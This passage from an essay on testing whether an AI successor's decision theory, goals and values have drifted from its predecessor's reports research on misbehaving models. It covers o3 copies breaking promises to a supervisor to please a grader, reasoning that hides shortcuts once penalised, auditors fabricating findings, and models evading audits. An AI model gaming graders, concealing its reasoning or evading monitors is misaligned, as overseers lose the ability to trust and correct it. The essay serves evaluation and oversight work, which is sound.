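The training gave Kimi no new argument for CDT. In a sample answer from the first step, Kimi noted that slashing prices pays more whatever the other stallholder does, but also that an identical model would probably make the same choice, and it decided to hold its prices. In a sample from the last step, it considered the same two points and decided to slash. Incentives alone can therefore shift a model's attitude, even though the model presents its new choice as the conclusion of an argument.

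The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect with little effort, and ordinary training is unlikely to contain games this close to the textbook case. In more varied settings, the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker, and developers might easily train it away. One possible remedy is to have the model choose the policy it would want every instance of itself to follow. With the original payoffs, every answer would then cooperate, leaving no defection for training to reinforce. But if defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points, the best shared policy would be to cooperate only 75% of the time, so some answers would defect and the grading would reward them.

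### When and why the attitude changed

If a successor has switched between CDT and EDT, the tester can look for the cause by putting the same skill and attitude questions to earlier copies of the model, which developers usually save throughout training. If the attitude shifted during a stage of competitive games while the skill score stayed flat, incentives are the likely cause. If it shifted after the model trained on new papers about decision theory, the tester can examine their arguments. A shift caused by incentives isn't necessarily a mistake, but the principal needs a reason to accept it other than the successor having discovered something.

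The tester should also change the details that matter to each theory, such as the stakes, and check whether the model's answers change as the theory predicts. Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem holds $1,001 instead of $1 million, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking one box is then worth about $991 on average and taking both about $1,010, so EDT and FDT now agree with CDT on taking both. In the informal trial with seven chatbots, the researcher tried the smaller prize without specifying the predictor's accuracy. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Grok calculated averages of about $990 and $1,010 but still took one box. A model that does this may have learned "take one box" as the right answer to a famous puzzle.

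Other details, such as whose view the question mentions, should make no difference. If they change a successor's attitude, it has not settled on a decision theory. After its training, Kimi agreed in 18 of 20 attempts that it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma, up from none before. But when the researchers asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, Kimi said no all 20 times, because it reasoned its way to agreeing with the forum that cooperation is rational.

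In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test. They told nine language models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and had them play the prisoner's dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but stopped cooperating at higher levels, which is hard to explain under any of the theories.

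Models can also interpret the same similarity score differently. Most often, they took 60% to mean a 0.6 chance that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the payoffs used for Kimi, cooperating is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 and defecting is worth 0, so EDT recommends cooperating. In a few cases, models assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite. Cooperating is still worth 0.2, but defecting is now worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so EDT recommends defecting. Two systems that follow EDT can therefore choose differently in the same game because they make different assumptions about the other player. The tester should ask for those assumptions before concluding that a system has changed its decision theory.

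Kundu and colleagues also found that some models responded to similarity scores that were pure noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. A successor that reacts like this in a final bargain could make concessions to any counterpart that announces a high similarity score, even if the score is meaningless.

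The models' written reasoning helps somewhat to distinguish a decision theory from generosity. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models usually justified cooperation as best for themselves and seldom mentioned the total welfare of both players. Stated reasons may not show how a model chose, so changing the counterpart would give stronger evidence. The tester could draw the counterpart's number by lottery, using the odds in the predecessor's forecast, and still give the counterpart the unclaimed units. The successor's choice would then no longer be evidence about that number. A successor that had named 45 only because it suspected mirroring should return to 60, while one that values each unit the counterpart gets at 0.4 of its own should still name 45.

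The result also affects how the principal can supervise the successor. Anthropic points out that models inclined towards EDT may be better at cooperating with copies of themselves without communicating. This could make other agents more willing to cooperate with them, but could also make it riskier to use one copy to monitor another.

### Losses a counterpart could exploit

A tester can also look for offers on which the successor reliably loses money. *Extracting money from causal decision theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes one that exploits CDT. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She can have predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box contains money. A buyer who follows CDT therefore thinks at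 least one of the boxes has a 50% or higher chance of holding $3, values that box at $1.50 or more, and buys it. But whichever box it buys is empty 75% of the time, so it pays $1 for something worth $0.75 on average.

The seller can turn this into a certain loss. Suppose she fills the boxes and then, the day before the sale, offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that it will otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays. It could have kept its 20 cents by refusing both the cancellation and the boxes.

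The blackmail puzzle in Anthropic's test exposes a different weakness in EDT. A scandal would cost a company $150 million. A perfect predictor sends the company a letter demanding $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the company will pay, or if there is a scandal and the company will refuse. Once the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying, because paying would mean there is no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, a company that always refuses loses $1.5 million on average. One that always pays loses $100.5 million, because it gets the letter in the 99% of cases without a scandal.

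An updateless agent would refuse to pay, but it can lose in other ways, such as by sticking to a threat against a counterpart that won't back down. The tester should therefore ask the successor what commitments it would make before a bargain, then have capable counterparts try to exploit them. The principal needs to know about these losses whatever their philosophical significance. For example, a successor that follows CDT might be safe in a market where nobody can predict its choices, but unsuited to bargaining with a counterpart that has a copy of it.

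### Whether anyone can verify a decision theory

Decision theorists can't settle their dispute by comparing winnings, however often they repeat the experiment, because they disagree about which comparison matters. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box end up with about a million dollars, and people who take both end up with about a thousand. Defenders of EDT count the one-boxers' larger winnings as success. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor gave the two groups different boxes, and that anyone facing a given pair of boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both.

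The debate continues in papers such as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026). *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticises a statement of confidence in CDT for having no formal motivation, and proposes giving the field a firmer basis with structural equations, which state how each variable depends on others. These equations could expose hidden assumptions about causes, but people who agreed on them could still disagree about whether to treat their own choice as evidence of what a predictor has done.

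If no decision theory can be shown to be best, highly capable systems may never converge on one. A modest precaution is to instruct the successor to consult the principal before acting on a disputed argument in decision theory. This helps only if the principal understands the dispute well enough to answer.

A tester can still identify some errors without choosing between the theories. A system is wrong on any theory if it miscalculates what its own theory recommends, or if it changes its answer when someone relabels the options. It is also wrong if it names 45 because of mirroring when a lottery has set the counterpart's number. The theories also agree in many bargains. In the 60-or-45 example, EDT and CDT both recommend 60 unless the chance of mirroring is above about 0.104. If the tester has good evidence that the chance is only 0.05, the principal can reject the mirroring argument for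 45 without deciding which theory is right. If the chance is 0.3, the theories recommend different demands, and the principal has to decide whose attitude to follow.

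## Testing whether its goals have changed

A successor could forecast well, apply its decision theory correctly and still name 45 because it has a goal the predecessor lacked. The tester can look for this by holding both systems' beliefs fixed and comparing their choices.

In the 60-or-45 example, the tester tells both systems that a demand for 60 has a 0.8 chance of succeeding and a demand for 45 has a 0.95 chance. The predecessor should demand 60, and if it doesn't, either the test or the record of its values is wrong. A successor that had demanded 45 only because it gave 60 a 0.65 chance should now demand 60 too. If it believes the stated odds and still demands 45, a different forecast no longer explains its choice.

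Next, the tester destroys the counterpart's share, so the counterpart gets nothing whatever happens. A successor that had named 45 only because it counts the counterpart's gain at 0.4 of its own returns to 60, since there is no longer any gain to count. One that counts a breakdown as an extra loss of 50 stays at 45, because the change doesn't affect that loss.

### Other reasons for staying at 45

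Doubt about the stated odds can look like a dislike of breakdown. Suppose the successor itself puts the odds for 60 at 0.6 and averages that with the stated 0.8. At the resulting 0.7, it expects 42 from 60, slightly less than the 42.75 it expects from 45, so it chooses 45. A successor that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) might also assume that the stated odds leave out the chance that the counterpart mirrors it. The tester can rule out both explanations by drawing the counterpart's number by lottery, as in the decision theory tests, and letting the successor inspect the odds.

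Finally, the tester can remove the counterpart and offer the same gamble by itself. A successor that dislikes failed negotiations should then take the 0.8 chance of 60, while one that dislikes any risk of getting nothing should still take the 0.95 chance of 45. In the following table, each column keeps the changes to its left and adds one more.

| Why the successor first named 45 | Odds stated | Counterpart's share destroyed | Number drawn by lottery | No counterpart |
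|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gave 60 a lower chance | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It cares about the counterpart | 45 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It doubts the stated odds | 45 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| It suspects mirroring | 45 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| It dislikes failed negotiations | 45 | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| It dislikes any risk of getting nothing | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The tester also has to make sure both systems hold the same beliefs about what happens afterwards. A successor may avoid breakdown because it expects retaliation, or be generous because it expects the counterpart to return the favour. The tester should tell both systems that the parties will never meet again and that nobody else will learn the result. If the successor then returns to 60, its expectations about what would follow had changed, not its aims.

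Wording can distort the results of this test too, so the tester should again vary it and check whether the two systems differ from each other more than each one differs across wordings. A system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Measuring the weights

By varying the amounts, the tester can estimate how much weight the successor gives to each thing. To measure *L*, the extra loss it attaches to a breakdown, the tester keeps the counterpart's share destroyed and replaces the 60 with a prize of *x*, leaving the odds alone. The successor is indifferent when 0.8*x* − 0.2*L* equals 42.75 − 0.05*L*, so

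*L* = (0.8*x* − 42.75)/0.15.

A system with no extra dislike of breakdown switches to the riskier demand once *x* passes about 53.4. One that switches at about 62.8 has an *L* of 50. Each extra unit of *x* adds about 5.3 to the estimate of *L*, so the tester needs to vary *x* in small steps.

To measure *w*, the weight the successor puts on the counterpart's gain, the tester removes the risk. The successor chooses between 60 for the principal with 40 for the counterpart, and 45 for the principal with *y* for the counterpart. The amounts don't have to add up to 100. The successor is indifferent when *w* = 15/(*y* − 40). If it switches to the second option when *y* reaches 77.5, it gives the counterpart's gain 0.4 times the weight of the principal's. If it still refuses at 190, *w* is below 0.1.

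The tester can check these estimates by using them to predict new choices. If a successor has *w* = 0.2 and *L* = 20, either weight alone would leave its demand at 60. Together they make 60 worth 50.4 and 45 worth 52.2, so it should demand 45 in the original bargain. If it doesn't, its weights may depend on the situation, in which case measurements from small bargains will be a poor guide to a final one. The tester can check for this by multiplying all the shares by ten. A successor with a fixed *L* of 50 should return to the larger demand, because the loss is now small compared with the shares. If its dislike of breakdown grows with the stakes, it will stay at the smaller demand.

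Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the tester has to repeat each question and look for the amount at which the successor picks each option about half the time. The predecessor should take the whole test twice, to show how large a difference can appear when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check and notes that when researchers compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. A successor that differs from its predecessor on 5% of choices may therefore not have changed.

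### Changes between model versions

Differences between versions of real models can be much larger than that. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared how successive versions of the same models judged the same research papers. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked to rate accordingly, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and the later Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The later version was harsher on 19 papers and more lenient on none. Changing the instructions and the software around the models moved a given model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

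Stating the acceptance rate gave both versions the same figure to work from, and the gap remained, so different assumptions about the rate probably don't explain the disagreement. But the gap doesn't show which version had the better standards. The later version's acceptance rate was much closer to the stated 30%, so if the papers were typical, it may have become a better judge but also somewhat too strict.

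A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how a model that evaluates other agents affects their preferences. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. Eight identical runs in June, using the same dated model name, all gave exactly zero. The paper attributes this to a silent update. A measurement fault could also produce exactly zero every time, but *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a second case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A principal therefore needs a saved copy of the predecessor, because its name may later refer to a different system.

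Copies of a model saved during training can show when a preference changed, as they can for its decision theory. *Value Drifts* (2025) follows small Llama and Qwen models through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It measures how much their stances on topics like climate change and family values change, and when during training the changes happen. A principal could measure *w* and *L* at the same points in training.

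### Goal drift during a long task

An agent's behaviour can also drift away from its goal while it works, with no further training. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), researchers gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals, or had them pursue another goal for a while as a means to the original one. All the agents tended to drift more when the task required adapting over a long period and when they were under pressure to abandon the goal. This seemed to be partly because agents increasingly copied patterns from their earlier behaviour as the history grew longer.

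Something similar could happen in a negotiation. Suppose the principal tells the successor to build a good relationship with the counterpart as a way to get a larger share. After hundreds of friendly messages, the successor might accept a smaller share to protect the relationship. A fresh copy would still name 60 in the fixed-belief test, so the tester should also run the test on copies deep into a realistic negotiation.

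More recent agents resist direct pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had them run a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation and told them to maximise profit, and they mostly kept to that goal. But when the researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. This is a reason to give the successor the predecessor's recorded aims and reasons, and to be careful about giving it the full log of an unfinished negotiation. If a successor names 60 without the log and 45 with it, the tester should find out whether it learned something new about the counterpart from the log or only copied a habit of conceding.

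### Preferences passed on through training data

Developers often train one model on text another model wrote, and the new model can pick up the old one's preferences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised a "student" model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The student picked up the preference even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so neither reading the training data nor adding contrary statements would have prevented the transfer.

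The effect also occurs in models that handle images, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that it can grow as the student trains on more of the teacher's data. The teacher influenced the student's wording even when the teacher, the student and a control model all picked the same image. In the 334 cases where this happened, the student's wording was closer to the teacher's in 168, the control's was closer in 71, and the two tied in 95.

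A model might also pass on its preferences when it only rates another model's answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes a test in which a biased judge compares answers written by a neutral model. The researchers then train one copy of the neutral model on the answers the judge preferred and another on those it rejected. If the judge passes on its bias, the two copies should differ.

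A predecessor that writes its successor's training data may pass on its mistakes as well as the aims the principal wants to keep, and a third model could add preferences that nobody intended. A preference for owls would do little harm in a bargain, but a slightly higher *w* from the same source could determine what the successor demands. The principal should therefore record which models wrote or rated the training data.

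### How training spreads traits it doesn't reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a mathematical account of how reinforcement learning can change traits that the reward doesn't target. Let *s* be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait is then

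Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*),

the covariance between the two. Biologists know a more general form of this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in the answers that training makes more likely, whether or not it helped to earn the reward.

Suppose a fifth of a model's practice bargains contain an unnecessary concession. The reward counts only the principal's share and doesn't depend on the concession, but answers with a concession also tend to contain more careful arithmetic. A training step therefore makes them 1.1 times as likely, raising their frequency from 20% to 22%. Over many steps, the model could become noticeably more generous.

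Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess, so following the hints earned more reward than guessing. A model that could already do the arithmetic would gain less from the hints and might not learn to follow them.

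Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, also examines which training pressures make some traits more common. Its framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is to work out what the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's answers, will reward. If developers spread the same amount of training over 100 kinds of task instead of one, each specialised skill gets about a hundredth of the practice, but every task can give the model practice at guessing what the grader will reward.

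### Whether later versions side with the grader

A model that does what its grader rewards is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them with a stronger version of the fixed-belief test. They trained the beliefs into the model using thousands of invented articles, memos and papers, because a model may disbelieve what it reads in a prompt.

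One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one way of writing code and that users or the developer's leadership prefer the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. If each copy uses the style it learned the grader prefers more than the other copy does, the model is *reward-seeking*. The preferences must conflict because when the researchers described only one authority's preference in early trials, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please its users.

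They applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later copies sided more with the grader, while their responses to the other authorities changed comparatively little. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

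| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy could look more honest or much less honest than the early one, depending on what it thought earned reward. A principal who tested the model only when it believed the grader rewards honesty would have concluded that it was improving.

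To test the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), cautions that the result holds only for the kinds of task tested. It may also not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports that the method found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning.

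A tester could adapt the method to bargaining. They would train one copy of the successor to believe that graders reward large shares while its principal prefers a safe agreement, and another copy to believe the reverse. If the successor follows its principal, the first copy should name 45 and the second 60. If it follows the grader, the numbers should be reversed. The tester needs access to the successor's weights. They should also check that each copy uses what it learned, since models in the o3 study sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during a task.

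### Stated values and written reasoning

Asking the successor what it values takes much less work, but its answer may not match its choices. Researchers have given language models pairs of options that differ in several graded attributes, and fitted a statistical model to their choices. The fitted model predicted new choices well, so the language models were not choosing at random. But when asked which attribute had mattered most, they only partly identified the one that best explained the choice. A successor might say that it cares only about the principal's share while its choices imply a *w* of 0.3. The tester should then run more tests and, until they resolve the disagreement, predict the successor's behavior from its choices.

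A model's written reasoning can reveal more than its direct answer, because the model may mention considerations there that it would leave out of the answer. For example, the late copy of o3 often discussed breaking its promise in order to satisfy the grader. But on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 copies wrote about the grader in 30–32% of cases and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of cases, they took such actions without mentioning the grader.

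Training can widen that gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

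Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. Someone who read only its reasoning would have found about 89 at first and 80 later, and might have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the run to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Before relying on a successor's reasoning, the principal should find out whether its developers ever penalised what it wrote there. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

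### Comparing the models' internals

A tester with access to both systems' weights can look for changes that neither system has expressed. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's hidden states detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, so the representation had been affecting what the model did.

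That kind of intervention matters in bargaining. A successor has to represent the counterpart's interests just to forecast how the counterpart will respond, so finding such a representation doesn't show that the successor cares about the counterpart. The tester would have to weaken the representation while holding the successor's forecasts fixed, for instance with the lottery, and see whether the demand moves from 45 to 60.

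Soubki and colleagues point out that training can change how a model represents a trait, so a readout made for the predecessor may give a different value for the successor even if the trait hasn't changed. They avoided this by freezing the part of the model they measured. A principal can't do that if the successor has a new design, but can instead fit a separate readout to each system using the same labelled examples, and trust the comparison only if each readout predicts its own system's choices in the fixed-belief test.

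### Audits for hidden goals

All these tests look for changes that the tester has thought of. An *audit* searches more widely, typically by having one AI model question another across many scenarios and look for unintended behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors on models with hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. When the reward depended on how concerning the findings looked, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. When the reward depended on naming the hidden behaviour, the auditor learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

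Training produced better auditors when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when the audited models included some with nothing to find. A small model trained this way, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and almost never raised false alarms. It had learned to run controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the answers, instead of pressing the other model for a confession. Rosu and Wang also note that current auditing systems largely fail against models deliberately trained to resist them, so an audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence about a successor that might be hiding something.

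For a handover, the auditor should examine both the predecessor and the successor without knowing which is which. If the auditor reports a hidden concern for counterparts in both, the concern either predates the successor or comes from the auditor. If the auditor reports one only in the successor, the tester can use a fixed-belief test based on that finding to measure the size of the change.

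## Testing whether the change survives reflection

Suppose the goal tests show that the successor values each unit the counterpart gets at 0.4 of a unit for the principal, while the predecessor gave the counterpart's units no weight. The principal knows the size of the change but not whether to welcome it. A simple ban on all change would also block improvements. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests tying future decisions to the values people hold in 2026, in case society later comes to want things those people would hate. The commenter concedes that past civilisations with the same rule would probably have locked in values like the obedience of wives to their husbands.

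The better test is endorsement on reflection, but the principal first has to decide whose endorsement matters.

### Whose endorsement counts

The successor's approval of its own values is very weak evidence that they are wiser, because nearly any stable system approves of its values when it judges by them. With a weight of 0.4, the successor would count a return to the predecessor's demand of 60 as a loss of 2.85 units, whether the weight came from a good argument or an accident in training.

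The predecessor has the opposite bias. By its values, switching from 60 to 45 loses 5.25 units, so it will reject the switch if the tester asks only whether it likes the result. The tester can learn more by asking whether the successor's reasons rest on standards the predecessor already accepts. For example, the principal might be on record as caring about its allies' interests because they are people who can suffer. The successor could argue that the same reason applies to the counterpart.

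The principal's endorsement is the one that finally counts, because "wiser" means better by the principal's standards. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, 2026) quotes with approval a related standard that Anthropic published for its model Claude. Anthropic hopes Claude will follow the true ethics, if there is one that binds all rational agents. Failing that, it wants Claude to follow whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow towards. If there is neither, Claude should follow Anthropic's stated ideals, as refined by processes that "people initially committed to those ideals would readily endorse". In this last case, people who hold the original ideals endorse the process of change but don't have to approve each result. Similarly, a principal can approve a procedure for reflection before knowing what it will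 recommend.

The predecessor is still useful because the principal can hear an argument for the first time only once. The tester can start many fresh copies of the predecessor, vary what each one hears, and compare their verdicts. These verdicts are forecasts of what the principal would accept, so the tester should check them against the principal's own decisions on smaller changes.

### Why reflection can end in different places

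Philosophers often describe moral reasoning as a search for *reflective equilibrium*. You compare your general principles with your judgments about particular cases, and revise one or the other until they fit. There may be more than one way to do this. For example, someone who thinks a negotiator should get the largest possible share, but also that exploiting a desperate counterpart is wrong, can weaken the principle or give up the judgment.

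The order of the arguments can also affect the result. Suppose the predecessor starts with a weight of 0 on the counterpart's gain and accepts an argument only if it would move the weight by 0.2 or less. One argument supports a weight of 0.15 and another supports 0.3. If the predecessor hears the argument for 0.15 first, it moves to 0.15 and then to 0.3, which is above the turning point of about 0.26, so it now names 45. If it hears the argument for 0.3 first, it rejects that argument because the jump is too large, then accepts the argument for 0.15 and still names 60.

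Letting the predecessor reconsider arguments it rejected would remove this difference, since a copy at 0.15 would accept 0.3 on a second hearing. But an advocate could then lead it almost anywhere in small steps. Five steps of 0.2 would take the weight from 0 to 1, a change it would have refused in one step. Small steps can also be legitimate, as when students come to accept a surprising theorem. The tester can present the whole change to a fresh copy at once and, if that copy refuses, look for the step that changed the outcome.

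Real reflection has many more sources of variation. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one commenter asks whether someone trying to solve ethics should first read world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, since what they learn first will affect how they interpret the rest. Another doubts that people already have complete values to discover. On this view, people extend their values as they meet unfamiliar situations, and could legitimately do so in several ways. Two copies of the predecessor might therefore disagree without either having made a mistake.

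People also differ in how many of their convictions they protect from argument. Someone who reflects *conservatively* holds certain convictions fixed and judges new ideas by them, while someone who reflects *open-mindedly* tries to learn as much as possible before forming convictions. (This is separate from open-minded updatelessness.) Conservative reflection can preserve an old mistake. Open-minded reflection may never reach a conclusion, or may reach one that depends on who gave the advice. A principal can mix the two, for instance by fixing whose interests the bargain should serve but leaving open how much weight a counterpart deserves.

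No neutral procedure can make these choices for the principal. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work on idealised values, the values you would have after ideal reflection, for the view that the process is "choices all the way down". If two procedures give different answers, the principal has to choose which to trust or how to combine them. It should therefore write down the conditions it regards as fair before anyone runs the test, or it may favour whichever conditions give the answer it wants.

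### Putting the successor's case to the predecessor

The tester first separates out any forecasts in the successor's case, such as a claim that humiliated counterparts tend to retaliate, and checks them against evidence, because a false forecast might persuade the predecessor to change its values. The tester then asks a different system, or human experts, to write the strongest objections to the rest of the case, and lets the successor reply.

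Next, the tester gives the arguments and objections to fresh copies of the predecessor in different orders. Five pieces of text have 120 possible orders, so a random sample of 20 is more practical. Each copy can ask questions and return to earlier points, then states what weight it endorses and which argument persuaded it. The tester shouldn't reveal who wrote the case, because a copy might defer to a more capable system without judging its reasons.

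If 18 of 20 copies accept the change, the order of the arguments probably matters little. If only 10 accept it, the tester should find out which arguments those 10 heard first. Even unanimous acceptance is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 independent judges, because the copies share blind spots, and an argument that exploits one could persuade them all.

### The sham-argument control

A comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* compares reflection to finding the prime factors of an enormous number. After a hundred years of searching, you have found only 2 and 7. Someone suggests another divisor, and you confirm it by division. The same person then hypnotises you into believing that the answer is 2 × 2. Another person changed your mind both times, but only the first change was an improvement. Another commenter replies that a number has the same factors whatever method you use, whereas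 there may be no correct answer about your values apart from the one your reflection reaches.

The tester can measure how easily bad arguments persuade the predecessor, which can't check a new value the way it can check arithmetic. The tester asks an advocate as able as the successor to argue for a change that the principal already knows to be bad. Fresh copies of the predecessor hear this argument under the same conditions as the successor's argument for its own change. The tester also needs arguments for known improvements, such as changes that the principal has already accepted but that the tester has removed from the copies' records.

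Suppose the copies accept 80% of the real improvements and 70% of the sham ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a change is an improvement by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. If the principal began with a 20% chance that the successor's values had drifted, acceptance lowers that chance only to 17.9%, still above the 12.5% threshold from the squared-loss example. The following figures show how the result changes with the sham acceptance rate if the copies still accept 80% of real improvements.

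| Sham changes accepted | Acceptance multiplies the odds by | Chance of drift after acceptance | Chance of drift after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.14 | 17.9% | 27.3% |
| 40% | 2.00 | 11.1% | 42.9% |
| 10% | 8.00 | 3.0% | 52.9% |

The chance of drift would fall below 12.5% only if the predecessor's copies accepted fewer than about 46% of the sham changes. Estimating their acceptance rate requires many different sham cases. Even if the copies refused all 20 cases in a test, their true acceptance rate could be as high as about 14%. Giving one sham case to 20 copies would only show how they respond to that case.

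Sham changes are hard to choose. The predecessor will easily reject an absurd one, such as giving everything to the counterpart, which reveals little about how it handles subtle arguments. But if a change is plausible, the principal may not be sure it is bad. One solution is to use pairs of incompatible changes. For example, one advocate argues that the counterpart's gain deserves a weight of 0.4, and another argues that the principal should welcome the counterpart's losses because a weaker counterpart is less of a threat. At most one of these changes is right, so if copies accept the first 80% of the time and the second 70%, there is a bad change that they accept at least 70% of the time.

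The successor should not write the sham cases, because it could argue them badly on purpose to make its own case look better. The tester can instead have another system of similar ability write them and reward that system when its cases are accepted. Raters who don't know where each case came from can then compare the quality of the arguments.

### Rating arguments when the conclusion is disputed

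Those raters need a way to judge an argument without first deciding whether its conclusion is true. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is often possible for *conceptual* questions, which have no accessible right answer and no agreed method of settling them, but on which people can still make progress by debating. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that an objection about infinite happiness is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases.

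The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset now contains 1,461 expert-rated arguments against 560 short texts that each defend a position. For each argument, the experts rate how central the criticised point is, how well the criticism succeeds, and whether it is correct and clear, among other things, then give an overall rating. Models rate the same arguments, and according to Epoch AI, a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average.

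One example is an attempt to derive an "ought" from facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because reporting someone's moral belief is only stating a fact. A better critic objects that the second premise implies we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The experts rated this objection between 0.95 and 1.

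Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the bad objection a score of 0.9 and called it devastating. A predecessor that makes such mistakes could accept a drifted successor's case because it sounds like good philosophy. Cooper and colleagues found that models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these errors after seeing a few worked examples, so the tester could give the predecessor similar examples before the test.

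LMCA has limits as a standard. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, although Cooper and colleagues report that raters agreed with each other more closely than models agreed with them. In the 2025 version, model-written criticisms were disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could score well partly by recognising the writing style. A skilled advocate for a bad change can write in whatever style a judge associates with quality. It might also produce an *obfuscated argument*, which is so complicated that the judge can't find the flaw. The clarity rating is partly meant to catch these arguments.

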